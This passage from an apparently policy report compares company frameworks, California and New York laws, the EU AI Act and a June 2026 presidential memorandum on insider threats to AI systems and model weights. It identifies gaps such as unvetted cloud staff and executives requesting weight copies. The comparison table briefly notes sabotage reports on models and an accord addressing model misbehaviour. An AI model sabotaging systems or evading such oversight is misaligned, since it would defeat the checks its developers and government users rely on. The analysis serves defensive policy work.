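The presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to addressing staff. In it, Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises that simulate attacks, and help with vetting personnel. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms that this effort is voluntary.

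Government vetting could draw on intelligence files that companies can't see. However, the memorandum doesn't specify which staff the vetting would cover or what officials would check, and no company has to accept it.

Another part of the memorandum requires government agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause seems to be aimed more at companies than at rogue employees. Taken literally, however, it also means that no engineer at a supplier should be able to change such a system secretly, which would require something like multi-party authorisation with the government as the second party.

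Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. This penalty could matter a great deal to a supplier with large defence contracts, but it would not affect a developer that has none. The memorandum also protects only the systems that the government uses, so a company could secure those and leave its consumer chatbot open to anyone in the release team.

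### How the texts compare

| Text | Binding? | Does anyone outside check? | Insiders covered | Theft or tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025; since replaced) | No | Expert input | Those without access to systems that process weights | Theft |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | No, but California can enforce it | External review if the trust requests one | None named in the version summaries | Sabotage reports cover models, not staff |
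| OpenAI (April 2025) | As above | No routine check of security | No separate classes | Mainly theft |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | As above | No routine check of security | From SL3 upwards | Mainly theft |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Attorney general; no required audit | Anyone inside the company | Both, for unreleased weights |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | New state office | Much as in California | Much as in California |
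| EU AI Act and code | Act: yes. Code: voluntary | AI Office | Insiders generally, with checks on those near the weights | Both |
| White House accord | No | External auditor | No staff rule in the published milestones | Misbehaviour by models |
| NSPM-11 | On agencies only | Agencies, as customers | Vetting help for willing companies | Both, but tampering only in systems the government uses |

### Who is left out

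An insider needs some access to the weights to copy them, so a promise that covers only basic insiders leaves out most of the risk of weight theft. At the hypothetical developer, it would cover none of the three weight-theft scenarios, which together make up more than half of the expected yearly loss.

Stopping basic insiders is worthwhile, because one could steal a colleague's password or find a folder that somebody forgot to lock. But more sophisticated insiders are harder to stop, and a customer who reads that a developer is protected against "insider risk" may not realise that the protection doesn't cover them.

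Another gap is that none of these texts specifically requires a second person to approve a chief executive's request for a copy of the weights. The company's leaders write the framework, set the security goal and hire the auditor, so an executive who wants an exception may supervise the people who should refuse it. California's law makes it riskier to order staff to ignore a published framework, and the accord's board committees could help if their members are independent and ask difficult questions.

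Company policies and laws cover cloud staff only partly, at best. Anthropic's dispute shows that a developer and its readers can disagree about whether these people are insiders, and the European background checks apply to "employees and contractors", which may not include a cloud provider's technicians. A developer could settle this in its contracts by requiring the provider to vet anyone who can reach the machines and limit their access. At present, it could probably satisfy every American text in the table without such a requirement.
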